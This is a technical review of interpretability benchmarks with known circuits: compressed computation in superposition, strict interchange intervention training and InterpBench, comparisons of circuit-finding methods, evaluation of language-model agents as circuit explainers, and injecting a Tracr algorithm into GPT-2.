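This method needs two neurons for each feature. A network with fewer neurons must share them between features, which works only if the features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues chose a task that requires ReLU because a network that only has to copy its inputs gains nothing from ReLU and learns to avoid it.

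Known theoretical limits allow considerable sharing of this kind. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m$ features requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. The bound allows the number of neurons, but not the number of parameters, to grow much more slowly than the number of features. It does not establish whether ordinary training ever finds such a solution.

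### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method splits a network's weights into components, each meant to carry out one mechanism, and they needed networks with known mechanisms to test it on. One of these networks takes 100 numbers between −1 and 1, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and has to return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix writes each number along its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of that matrix reads the outputs. A single MLP with 50 neurons sits between the two matrices.

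The residual stream carries the $x_i$ through to the output, which leaves 100 ReLU functions for 50 neurons. The naive solution is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the others. When the input of an ignored function is active, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac16,$$

so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, at about 0.06. It also treated all inputs much the same: an input of 1 gave an output of roughly 1.6, where the correct answer was 2.

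Braun and colleagues took the 100 functions as the ground truth, and their method found components that each handled one input. When they removed half of the components but kept the one that handled a given input, the output for that input hardly changed. This is good evidence that the components separate the inputs, but weaker evidence that the network computes 100 separate ReLUs, which the researchers assumed rather than found.

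They had doubts about that assumption because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on how rare the inputs were than computation in superposition should. They could not establish this, and they called the solution "compressed computation" to avoid confusing it with computation in superposition.

### Help from a noisy residual stream

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random directions are nearly orthogonal, but not exactly. With 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size, so a little of every input leaks into every other output. If $W_E$ is the matrix that writes the inputs into the stream, then

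$$\hat{y} = W_E^T W_E\,x + \mathrm{MLP}(x), \qquad W_E^T W_E = I - M,$$

where $M$ contains the leaks with their signs reversed. The correct output is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. After subtracting what the stream already supplies, the MLP has to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

So its real task includes an extra term that mixes the inputs. Braun and colleagues had noticed that the stream supplied only a noisy copy of the inputs, but they did not notice that the noise could explain the low loss.

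A simplified case shows how the extra mixing term can lower the loss. Suppose that only one input is active, and that the neurons it reaches are on when it is positive and off when it is negative. For positive inputs, the MLP is then a linear map through 50 neurons that has to imitate $I + M$. Without mixing, $I + M$ is just the identity matrix. All 100 directions then matter equally, so any map through 50 neurons misses half of the total, and the loss is at least 0.083. With mixing, $I + M$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can cover the 50 largest and reach a lower loss. However, it misses the mixing term entirely for negative inputs, and this error grows with the square of $M$.

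The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues trained an MLP directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and reproduced the original results. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they used random mixing matrices with increasingly large entries, the loss fell until the entries' standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. The trained network's neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 strongest directions of $I + M$.

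Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the noise only helps training find a good solution, which would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, and the loss went straight back to the naive level.

They did not fully explain the network, which is why the title includes "probably". A set of weights that they derived from $M$ alone, without training, also beat the naive loss, but these weights were less sparse than the trained network's and did not match its loss. Even so, the experiments with $M = 0$ are hard to reconcile with the original interpretation, since a network that really shared its neurons among 100 ReLUs should not need noisy targets.

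### A change of loss

Removing the residual connection makes the task clean but leaves the network with the naive solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed it and also changed the loss, from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. (Heimersheim is also an author of the two earlier papers.)

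One error of 1 and four errors of ½ both give a total squared error of 1. The fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case but only ¼ in the second, so the new loss favours a network that computes every function roughly over one that computes half of them perfectly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly a network spread its errors by dividing the standard deviation of the error across the 100 functions by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 under squared error and below 0.05 for every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8. On the fourth-power loss, the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. There was no mixing term left to exploit, so the trained network probably did better by sharing neurons.

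They then worked out how the network does it. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When an input is 1, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34, and the others receive about −0.02, which ReLU sets to zero. The output weights then map the codeword to a peak at the matching output. Codewords overlap, so some of the signal leaks into other outputs. The network keeps this leakage small by making all its outputs somewhat too low, so it computes 100 functions only approximately.

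An intervention supports this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values from one input and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of codewords with the same length, the largest output was the one for the codeword whose neurons received the values. The input is therefore encoded in which neurons are active, not in their exact values.

The same paper also shows that high cosine similarity does not guarantee a similar loss. The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the matrix that comes closest to undoing them), with a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two. Yet replacing the trained output weights with that pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%, mostly because the input weights had adapted to the trained output weights. A network trained with the pseudoinverse from the start came within 5% of the original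 loss.

In separate experiments, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) confirm in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the loss matters. They trained 400 small networks and measured the interference left when the best linear reader recovers each feature, relative to the theoretical minimum for that number of features and dimensions. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error came within 0.02% of the minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. But random directions also reach the minimum, so a low score shows that the features are readable but doesn't show that training found a special arrangement of them.

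Similarly, the particular choice of codewords seems to matter little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from codewords they designed to overlap as little as possible, and fitted only three numbers: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the output. The best of these networks had a loss only 12% above the trained network's. Using the trained network's own codewords with the same three numbers did no better, at 13%. Most of the remaining gap comes from variations in the individual weights that they could only partly explain.

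They now plan to use the network for its original purpose, as a ground truth for testing methods that split weights into mechanisms. That ground truth comes from reverse engineering the network after training, whereas a compiled model's mechanisms are known from the start. They can confirm a method's result if it finds the codewords, but they can't yet check any structure it finds in the unexplained variations.

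## Training a new transformer to follow a compiled circuit

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network before working out its mechanism, whereas Gupta and colleagues start from a compiled model whose mechanism they know. They create a transformer with random weights and decide which of its heads and MLPs will correspond to those in the compiled model. Training then adjusts every weight, unlike linear compression, which leaves the compiled layers frozen.

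Many mechanisms give the same answers, so training the new model only to answer correctly would not ensure that it follows the compiled circuit. It must also respond to interventions as the compiled model does. If an experimenter replaces the output of a head in one model and of its counterpart in the other, both models should give the same altered answer. InterpBench is a collection of 86 models made this way.

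### Training on interventions

The basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Geiger and colleagues wanted to make networks generalise better by training in causal structure that a person already understands, rather than to build test cases. In one of their tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the first digit determines which of the others is the answer.

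IIT needs a high-level model, which is a small program with named variables, and an alignment, which assigns each variable to some part of the network. Write $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when the variable $V$ has the value it would take on a source input $s$. Training makes the same swap in the high-level model $M^H$ and in the network $M^L$, and penalises any difference between the results:

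$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network aligned with $V$. The gradient flows back through both of the network's runs, so training also adjusts the weights that produced the swapped-in value.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. It has two hidden units,

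$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and returns "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. On the four possible inputs the sum is 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so every answer is right. The program they align with it stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another, then combines them.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first unit makes both variables in the program 1, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the answer is "false". The network's correct answers depend on the extra 0.05 that each unit gets from the other input, and the swap removes those contributions. Two units and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 possible swaps, of which six go wrong. The interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which program and network agree, is therefore 81.25%. A single training step on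 one swap raises it to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

If the IIT loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program and the network produce the same output under every aligned swap. This guarantee covers only the parts of the network included in the alignment.

### What the older training never tests

Gupta and colleagues show the gap with a network that has to compute $3x + 2$. It has three nodes and returns $a + b - c$. Only $a$ belongs to the intended circuit, and it does compute $3x + 2$. The other two nodes both compute $x$, so they cancel. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the possible swaps give:

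| Swapped | a | b | c | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 14 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| b | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| b and c | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

IIT with an ordinary loss for accuracy tests only the first two rows, and the network passes both perfectly. But $b$ and $c$ each affect the answer, so a benchmark whose answer key listed only $a$ would penalize a circuit-finding tool for correctly reporting $b$ and $c$.

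Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds the missing tests. It also swaps parts that lie outside the circuit, and penalises the network if the answer moves. The full recipe has three losses. With $y_b$ as the correct output for the base input, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M^L(b)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big),$$

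$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big),$$

summed over pairs of inputs. Here $V^H$ is a random variable of the compiled model and $V^L$ a random part of the new one that has no counterpart there. The loss function is again cross-entropy or squared error, depending on the task. In the original version each batch leads to three separate weight updates, one per loss.

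The strictness loss competes with the others, so its weight matters. Gupta and colleagues gave the first two losses a weight of 1 and chose a strictness weight between 0.4 and 10 for each task; frac_prevs, the program that computes a running fraction of x's, needed 10. In short trial runs on four tasks, a strictness weight half that of the other losses worked best on average. The parts outside the circuit interfered more when the weight was lower, and agreement on aligned swaps fell when it was higher.

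A model can get a perfect strictness score even if nodes outside the circuit contribute to its answer. Suppose that $a$ computes only $3x$ and a node outside the circuit always writes 2. Swapping that node's output between inputs replaces a 2 with a 2, so the loss does not penalize the node, although the answer depends on it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that parts outside the circuit can contribute constants in this way. The loss also covers only inputs from the task's distribution, and the outputs of these parts may vary on other inputs.

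### Eighty-six models

Of the 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the 85 models in their main evaluation and added the remaining 69 later.

The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in a Tracr model, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP corresponds to that layer's MLP. The new heads have half the internal dimension of the compiled heads, and the new MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, a common ratio in trained transformers. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card.

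The circuit does not have to come from a compiler. For the 86th model, Gupta and colleagues simplified a circuit that other researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the simplified circuit, one component finds the position of the repeated name, a second uses that position to mark the name as excluded, and a third raises the probability of all the other names. They trained a six-layer transformer to follow this circuit, assigning a whole layer to each component. The correct explanation of the new model is the circuit it was trained on, so it doesn't matter here whether GPT-2 really works this way.

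All 16 main models reached 100% on held-out data for both interchange intervention accuracy and strict accuracy, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the answer unchanged. Nearly all of the 69 later models scored at least 99.9% on both measures, but a model that counts how often each token occurs had a strict accuracy of 99.6%.

### Testing the circuits

Gupta and colleagues also swapped the output of every head and MLP in turn and counted how often the answer became wrong. For numerical tasks, they treated an error of 0.05 or more as wrong. In 11 of the 16 SIIT models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the answer practically every time. Outside the circuits, swapping a component changed the answer at most 9% of the time, in frac_prevs. The next largest effect was 4%, in a model that extracts the unique tokens from a list, and everywhere else it was at most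 1%.

The Tracr models showed the same separation. Models trained with plain IIT on the same tasks did not, and several of their supposedly unused parts had large effects. So the problem in the $3x + 2$ example occurs in practice, and the strictness loss largely removes it.

Some components inside the circuits, however, had little effect. One component in the circuit for the identity task, which returns its input, had no effect, and in the unique-token model the typical circuit component changed only 14% of the answers. A component belongs to one of these circuits if it has a counterpart in the compiled program, and a few counterparts do very little.

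Other ablations are a harder test, because training used only swaps. Replacing a single component's output with its average still had almost no effect for components outside the circuit, but for those inside it, this often changed far fewer answers than swapping did. Replacing outputs with zeros separated the two groups less clearly. In a model that subtracts the running fraction of closing brackets from that of opening ones, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers, and zeroing the worst one changed all of them. In frac_prevs, zeroing the worst one changed 43%.

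Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it sets a component's output to a value the component may never produce. They add that most of the components involved have small outputs that vary little from input to input, which is what we would expect from the constant-2 loophole. They also found exceptions, such as the last MLP in a model that counts words by length, and could not explain what that MLP does.

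Constant contributions do not explain the most awkward result, which is that the accuracy of frac_prevs fell from 100% to zero when all the components outside the circuit were replaced by their averages at once. The average of a constant is that constant, so replacing components that always write the same thing would have changed nothing. In the same test, the bracket model kept 53% of its accuracy, and the 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100%.

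They reply that numerical tasks are less forgiving, because any error above 0.05 counts, while a classifier only has to rank the right answer first. Replacing many activations at once can also push a model into states it never normally reaches, as it would in a realistic network. Both points are fair, and small errors from several components can add up. But loosening the threshold helps frac_prevs only slowly, with 29% of its answers within 0.1 of the original, 84% within 0.25, and 99% within 0.5. The answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 could turn a quarter into a half. For this model at least, it is safe to say that the circuit predicts what happens when one component at a time takes a value from another input, but not that the circuit could do the task without the rest of the network.

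### How closely they resemble ordinary models

The close match in weights between the SIIT and ordinary versions of frac_prevs is one piece of evidence for realism. But it covers only one matrix in one task, and two networks with the same histogram of weights can have very different mechanisms.

A second test compares how the models behave under analysis. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, the method that discards connections one by one, on Tracr, SIIT and ordinarily trained models of the same task. They varied the threshold for discarding, replaced everything ACDC had rejected by its average, and recorded the accuracy that remained. If two models look alike to ACDC, their accuracies should rise and fall together as the threshold changes. In 11 randomly chosen tasks the SIIT models consistently tracked the ordinary ones better than the Tracr models did. They report the averages over five tasks:

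| Model | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Tracr | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.86 |

The IIT weights also diverged slightly less, at 0.12 against 0.16 for SIIT. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support any claim, but SIIT's strictness may make networks slightly less realistic, since ordinary training can use every part of a network.

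The correlations were not measured on the released models, so this test provides only limited evidence about them. To keep the number of connections equal, Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and ordinary models in the comparison the same architecture as the Tracr model, whereas the released models have extra heads and different dimensions.

The models are still unrealistic in some ways. Each runs only one small algorithm. They also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them. Their gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change inside the network, are very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this comes from training until both intervention accuracies reach 100%. The small gradients can't be seen in a histogram of weights, but they matter a great deal to any method that uses gradients.

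### Which circuit-finding methods do best

Because the circuit is known, Gupta and colleagues could score a method's output directly against it, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scoring treats each head as a whole, merging its parts, because SIIT does not control whether a head performs its function through where it attends or what it copies.

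They compared ACDC with four alternatives. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the network by gradient descent, under pressure to switch off as much as possible, and comes in a version that masks components and one that masks connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids carrying out thousands of separate swaps. It estimates the effect of each connection as

$$(a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

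the change in the activation between two inputs times the slope of the performance measure $m$. EAP with integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two inputs, ten in this experiment.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
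| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the chance that ACDC scores higher when one picks a result at random from each method, so 0.5 means no difference. The clearest gain is the second row. The paper that introduced ACDC had found it about as good as subnetwork probing, mostly on circuits that people had identified by hand, and the models with known circuits separate the two. Against the version that masks connections, ACDC's advantage is statistically significant but very small. (That combination is odd for the unpaired test the paper names. Several of its p-values are exact multiples of $1/2^{15}$, though, which is what a paired test on 16 models produces, and a paired test can detect a small advantage if it is consistent.)

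The last row shows no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to establish that. On a task that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

Plain EAP probably performed poorly because the gradients were small. If the output barely changes near the original activation, the gradient there is close to zero and so is the estimated effect, even if a full swap would change the answer. Averaging gradients over intermediate points includes the region where the output changes. Plain EAP's failure here may therefore be due as much to how the models were trained as to any weakness that would also appear in a language model.

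Later results partly support that doubt. For *MIB*, a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own SIIT model for indirect object identification. Training took 70 hours on a modern graphics card. They wanted one model on which they could judge whether circuits were right or wrong, because on the benchmark's natural language models they had to rely on faithfulness. Plain EAP did well on this model, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78 depending on the ablation. One variant of integrated gradients scored 0.81 and another 0.71, while random rankings scored 0.44.

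Exact patching carries out every swap and measures the effect instead of estimating it. Surprisingly, it scored only 0.28, well below chance, although the same method gave the most faithful circuits for the same task on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method was too slow to run on enough examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. Neither reason obviously explains a score that low, and with a single model it is hard to tell whether the method or the model caused it. The community competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted the benchmark, but its circuit track ranked methods by faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

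### Several circuits in one network

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to remove the restriction to one algorithm per model. They wanted a network with known circuits and polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things. Such a network could be used to test sparse autoencoders, which are largely meant to separate the things these neurons respond to.

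They designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates from a string, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained each circuit into its own transformer, then combined several circuits in one transformer. A token at the start of the input identifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it. The circuits have separate attention heads but share the same MLPs.

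Combining tasks creates problems that a single task does not have. If an experimenter swaps the task token between two inputs, the network may have to check whether brackets balance in a string of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace any tokens that the new task does not allow with random ones that it does. They also built a dataset with fixed shares of balanced strings and of strings that fail in different ways, because random strings of brackets almost never balance. On random strings, a network that always answers "unbalanced" is right about 99% of the time, and swaps between strings rarely change the answer.

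They also changed SIIT itself. The original method swaps only one unused part at a time, and they worried that the unused parts could take turns helping while the others were swapped. An extension of the earlier example shows that the blind spot is real. Let a network return

$$a + (b - c)(d - e),$$

where $a = 3x + 2$ and the other four nodes all compute $x$. Swapping any one of the four leaves one of the brackets at zero, so the answer stays correct, and swapping $a$ works as it should. But with a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping $b$ and $d$ together adds 9. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead swap each unused part with a probability of 50%, which would expose this network in a quarter of all draws.

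Their other main change was to add the three losses together and make one update per batch. This worked badly at first, which they traced to the Adam optimiser's long memory, so they shortened it. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models, but the 16 models of the main evaluation predate the changes. Joint swaps are meant to prevent failures like the collapse of frac_prevs when all its unused parts were averaged together, though nobody has reported repeating that test on the newer models.

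Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the combined models but ran out of time to check for polysemantic neurons or train a sparse autoencoder. They describe the next step as a chicken-and-egg problem because, if an autoencoder fails to find the expected features, the experiment alone cannot show whether the autoencoder is poor or SIIT has not put the features there. Knowing the circuit does not settle this, because SIIT fixes which MLP carries a variable but not how the MLP encodes it.

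They also reviewed the InterpBench tasks then available and found that some do not work as intended and others are pure memorisation. They judged five to be the most robust, including frac_prevs and the bracket-fraction task. These two are the numerical tasks, whose circuits held up worst when all the other components were averaged. Tasks with the cleanest circuits, such as looking up whether an emoji is positive or negative, often have the least to find.

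### Explaining the components

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its components do, but the compiled programs provide that answer too. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned InterpBench into AgenticInterpBench, a test of explanations. It has 84 circuits with 163 components in total, fewer than two per circuit on average. They left out indirect object identification because a language model might have memorized the published analysis.

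For each component they followed InterpBench's record of which trained part corresponds to which variable in the program. In frac_prevs, the first MLP corresponds to `is_x`, and one of the heads in the second layer to the running fraction. They then wrote a short description of each role and assigned one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | An MLP that transforms the value at each position | 72 |
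| Combiner | An MLP that merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | An MLP that detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | A head that summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | A head that moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The tested agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. A language model inspects a component's activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs an experiment to test it. If the result refutes the proposal, the model tries again, up to three times. On the first MLP of frac_prevs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the MLP's output for x differed strongly from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical to one another. The agent guessed that the MLP detects x, swapped its outputs for an x and another letter,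 and found that the answer changed by 97% to 99% of the expected amount. This is also a small independent confirmation that the trained MLP does the job of its compiled counterpart.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models from 2025 and early 2026:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
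| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Human graders mostly agreed with the result. The tag accuracies are less impressive than they look, because an agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running anything, would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%. Qwen barely beats that, and the best agent beats it by 15 points. The quality scores for the role descriptions are more informative, and none of the models reached 0.6.

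The agents' initial guesses usually fitted what they had observed, but their tests had more problems. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran but often tested only part of the claim. Skipping the tests lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points.

A correct description of the task is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model as HyVE and no prescribed procedure. It described the task correctly in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did. But it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

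They then tried three of the models on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. The circuit adds three numbers using ten identified components. For this circuit, people had to establish the reference answers by experiment. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's output was only correlated with the answer.

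## Distilling a compiled algorithm into GPT-2

Each model in InterpBench runs only one small algorithm, whereas an algorithm inside a language model shares its layers with many other abilities. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put a known algorithm into a language model by fine-tuning GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, to imitate a Tracr model. They wanted GPT-2 to solve a new task using variables a person could read off, without losing its ability to handle ordinary text.

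Distillation means training one network to imitate another. Here, GPT-2 has to match both the answers and the internal activations of a compiled network. This version of the compiled network lets each position see only itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-2.

### Three losses

The training objective is a sum of three terms, which Vergara-Browne and Soto weighted equally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

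$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the answers to the task. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned model and those of the original GPT-2 on ordinary web text, and it penalises any drift in how the model handles language. The algorithm loss brings in the compiled model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(Mh_i,\ c_i\big)\Big).$$

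Here $h_i$ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled model's, and $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model. The matrix $M$ maps GPT-2's 1,280 coordinates to the compiled model's labelled coordinates and is trained jointly with GPT-2.

As with the compressed sorting model, the cosine can be high even when a variable is encoded wrongly. The compiled model for one task has 30 variables, and if all were one-hot codes, GPT-2 could get one completely wrong and still score 29/30, or about 0.97.

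The algorithm loss also only requires the variables to be readable from the residual stream. GPT-2 could satisfy it by writing the variables there without using them, while computing the answer by another method and storing it elsewhere.

### Swapping what lies outside the subspace

To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto change the residual stream during training, just after layer $k$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that $M$ reads, which form the injected subspace. They keep the part of the activation inside this subspace and replace the rest with the corresponding part from another example in the batch:

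$$h' = Ph + \text{roll}\big((I-P)h\big),$$

where "roll" shifts the examples along by one. Because $M(I-P) = 0$, the swap leaves $Mh' = Mh$, so it doesn't alter any of the program's variables.

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, the first inside the subspace and the second outside, and two examples had activations (3, 8) and (5, 2). Swapping the second coordinate gives (3, 2) and (5, 8). If GPT-2 had stored its answer in that coordinate, each example would now get the other's answer, and the cross-entropy would rise. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have removed the shortcut, but the swap gives the later layers the kind of values they normally receive.

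The swap does for directions in the residual stream roughly what SIIT's strictness loss does for heads and MLPs outside a circuit, but only at one depth. In the layers before it, information can move freely between the subspace and the rest of the stream, so GPT-2 may compute the program's variables in any way. The swap doesn't fully constrain the later layers either. Tracr keeps every variable until the end, so the subspace holds the input tokens and all the intermediate results alongside the answer. A later layer could compute an answer from the tokens instead of using the program's.

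### Three tasks

One task is to recognise Shuffle-Dyck, a language of brackets in which each kind must balance separately but different kinds may cross, so `[(])` is valid. At each position, the program takes the number of opening brackets of each kind so far and subtracts the number of closing ones. It accepts the string if no difference is ever negative and all are zero at the end.

To read these variables from GPT-2, Vergara-Browne and Soto multiply the residual stream by $M$ and, for each variable, take the value whose entry is largest. On a prompt that contains `[(])`, this gives exactly what the program would compute:

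| Token | [ | ( | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brackets, opened minus closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round brackets, opened minus closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced so far | no | no | no | yes |

They demonstrate the decoding on this one string and do not give an accuracy for each variable over many inputs.

The other tasks are counting the x's in a sequence of up to 40 x's and y's, and adding two numbers of up to 450. For comparison, Vergara-Browne and Soto fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task without the algorithm loss or the swap, but with the same penalty for drifting on ordinary text.

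| Task | Original GPT-2 | Plain fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

(Always answering "yes" would score about 50% on Shuffle-Dyck, so the original model's 0% must mean that it did not answer in the expected form.)

Imitating the program lowers scores by about five points on addition and almost not at all on the other two tasks. It also does little damage to GPT-2's other abilities. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 569.7 on a collection of Shakespeare before training and between 569.9 and 572.4 after it. Accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage stayed within 0.1 points of the original 58.8%. On a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, scores rose for Shuffle-Dyck and fell for the other two tasks, by up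 to eight points. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran each experiment with only one random seed, so it is hard to tell whether changes of that size are meaningful.

### Does GPT-2 use the injected variables?

Vergara-Browne and Soto recognise that a variable can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about probes of the whole residual stream, which tend to detect that a quantity is present rather than what it does. To test for use, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the residual stream after layer $k$ of the Shuffle-Dyck model, either along the directions that encode the program's answer or along the same number of random directions. Noise along the answer's directions did more harm at every noise level. They conclude that this "suggests partially" that the model uses those directions.

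Random directions are a weak baseline. A few of them in a 1,280-dimensional space will mostly miss whatever the model relies on, and the swap has also trained the later layers to ignore nearly everything outside the subspace.

Noise can also do harm along a direction that the model never normally uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a toy network that writes its input $x$ into three coordinates as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is always zero in normal operation, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third. But noise in the second coordinate changes the output twice as much as the same noise in the third. They show that replacing activations within a subspace can mislead in a similar way, because the replacement can activate a dormant pathway that changes the output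 as if some feature had changed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks.

In the injected model, the swap makes a purely dormant pathway less likely, because the answer had to come through the subspace during training. More importantly, the noise test covers only the answer. GPT-2 would still pass if it classified the brackets by a different rule, stored the result where the program's answer belongs, and filled in the bracket counts because the algorithm loss rewards them.

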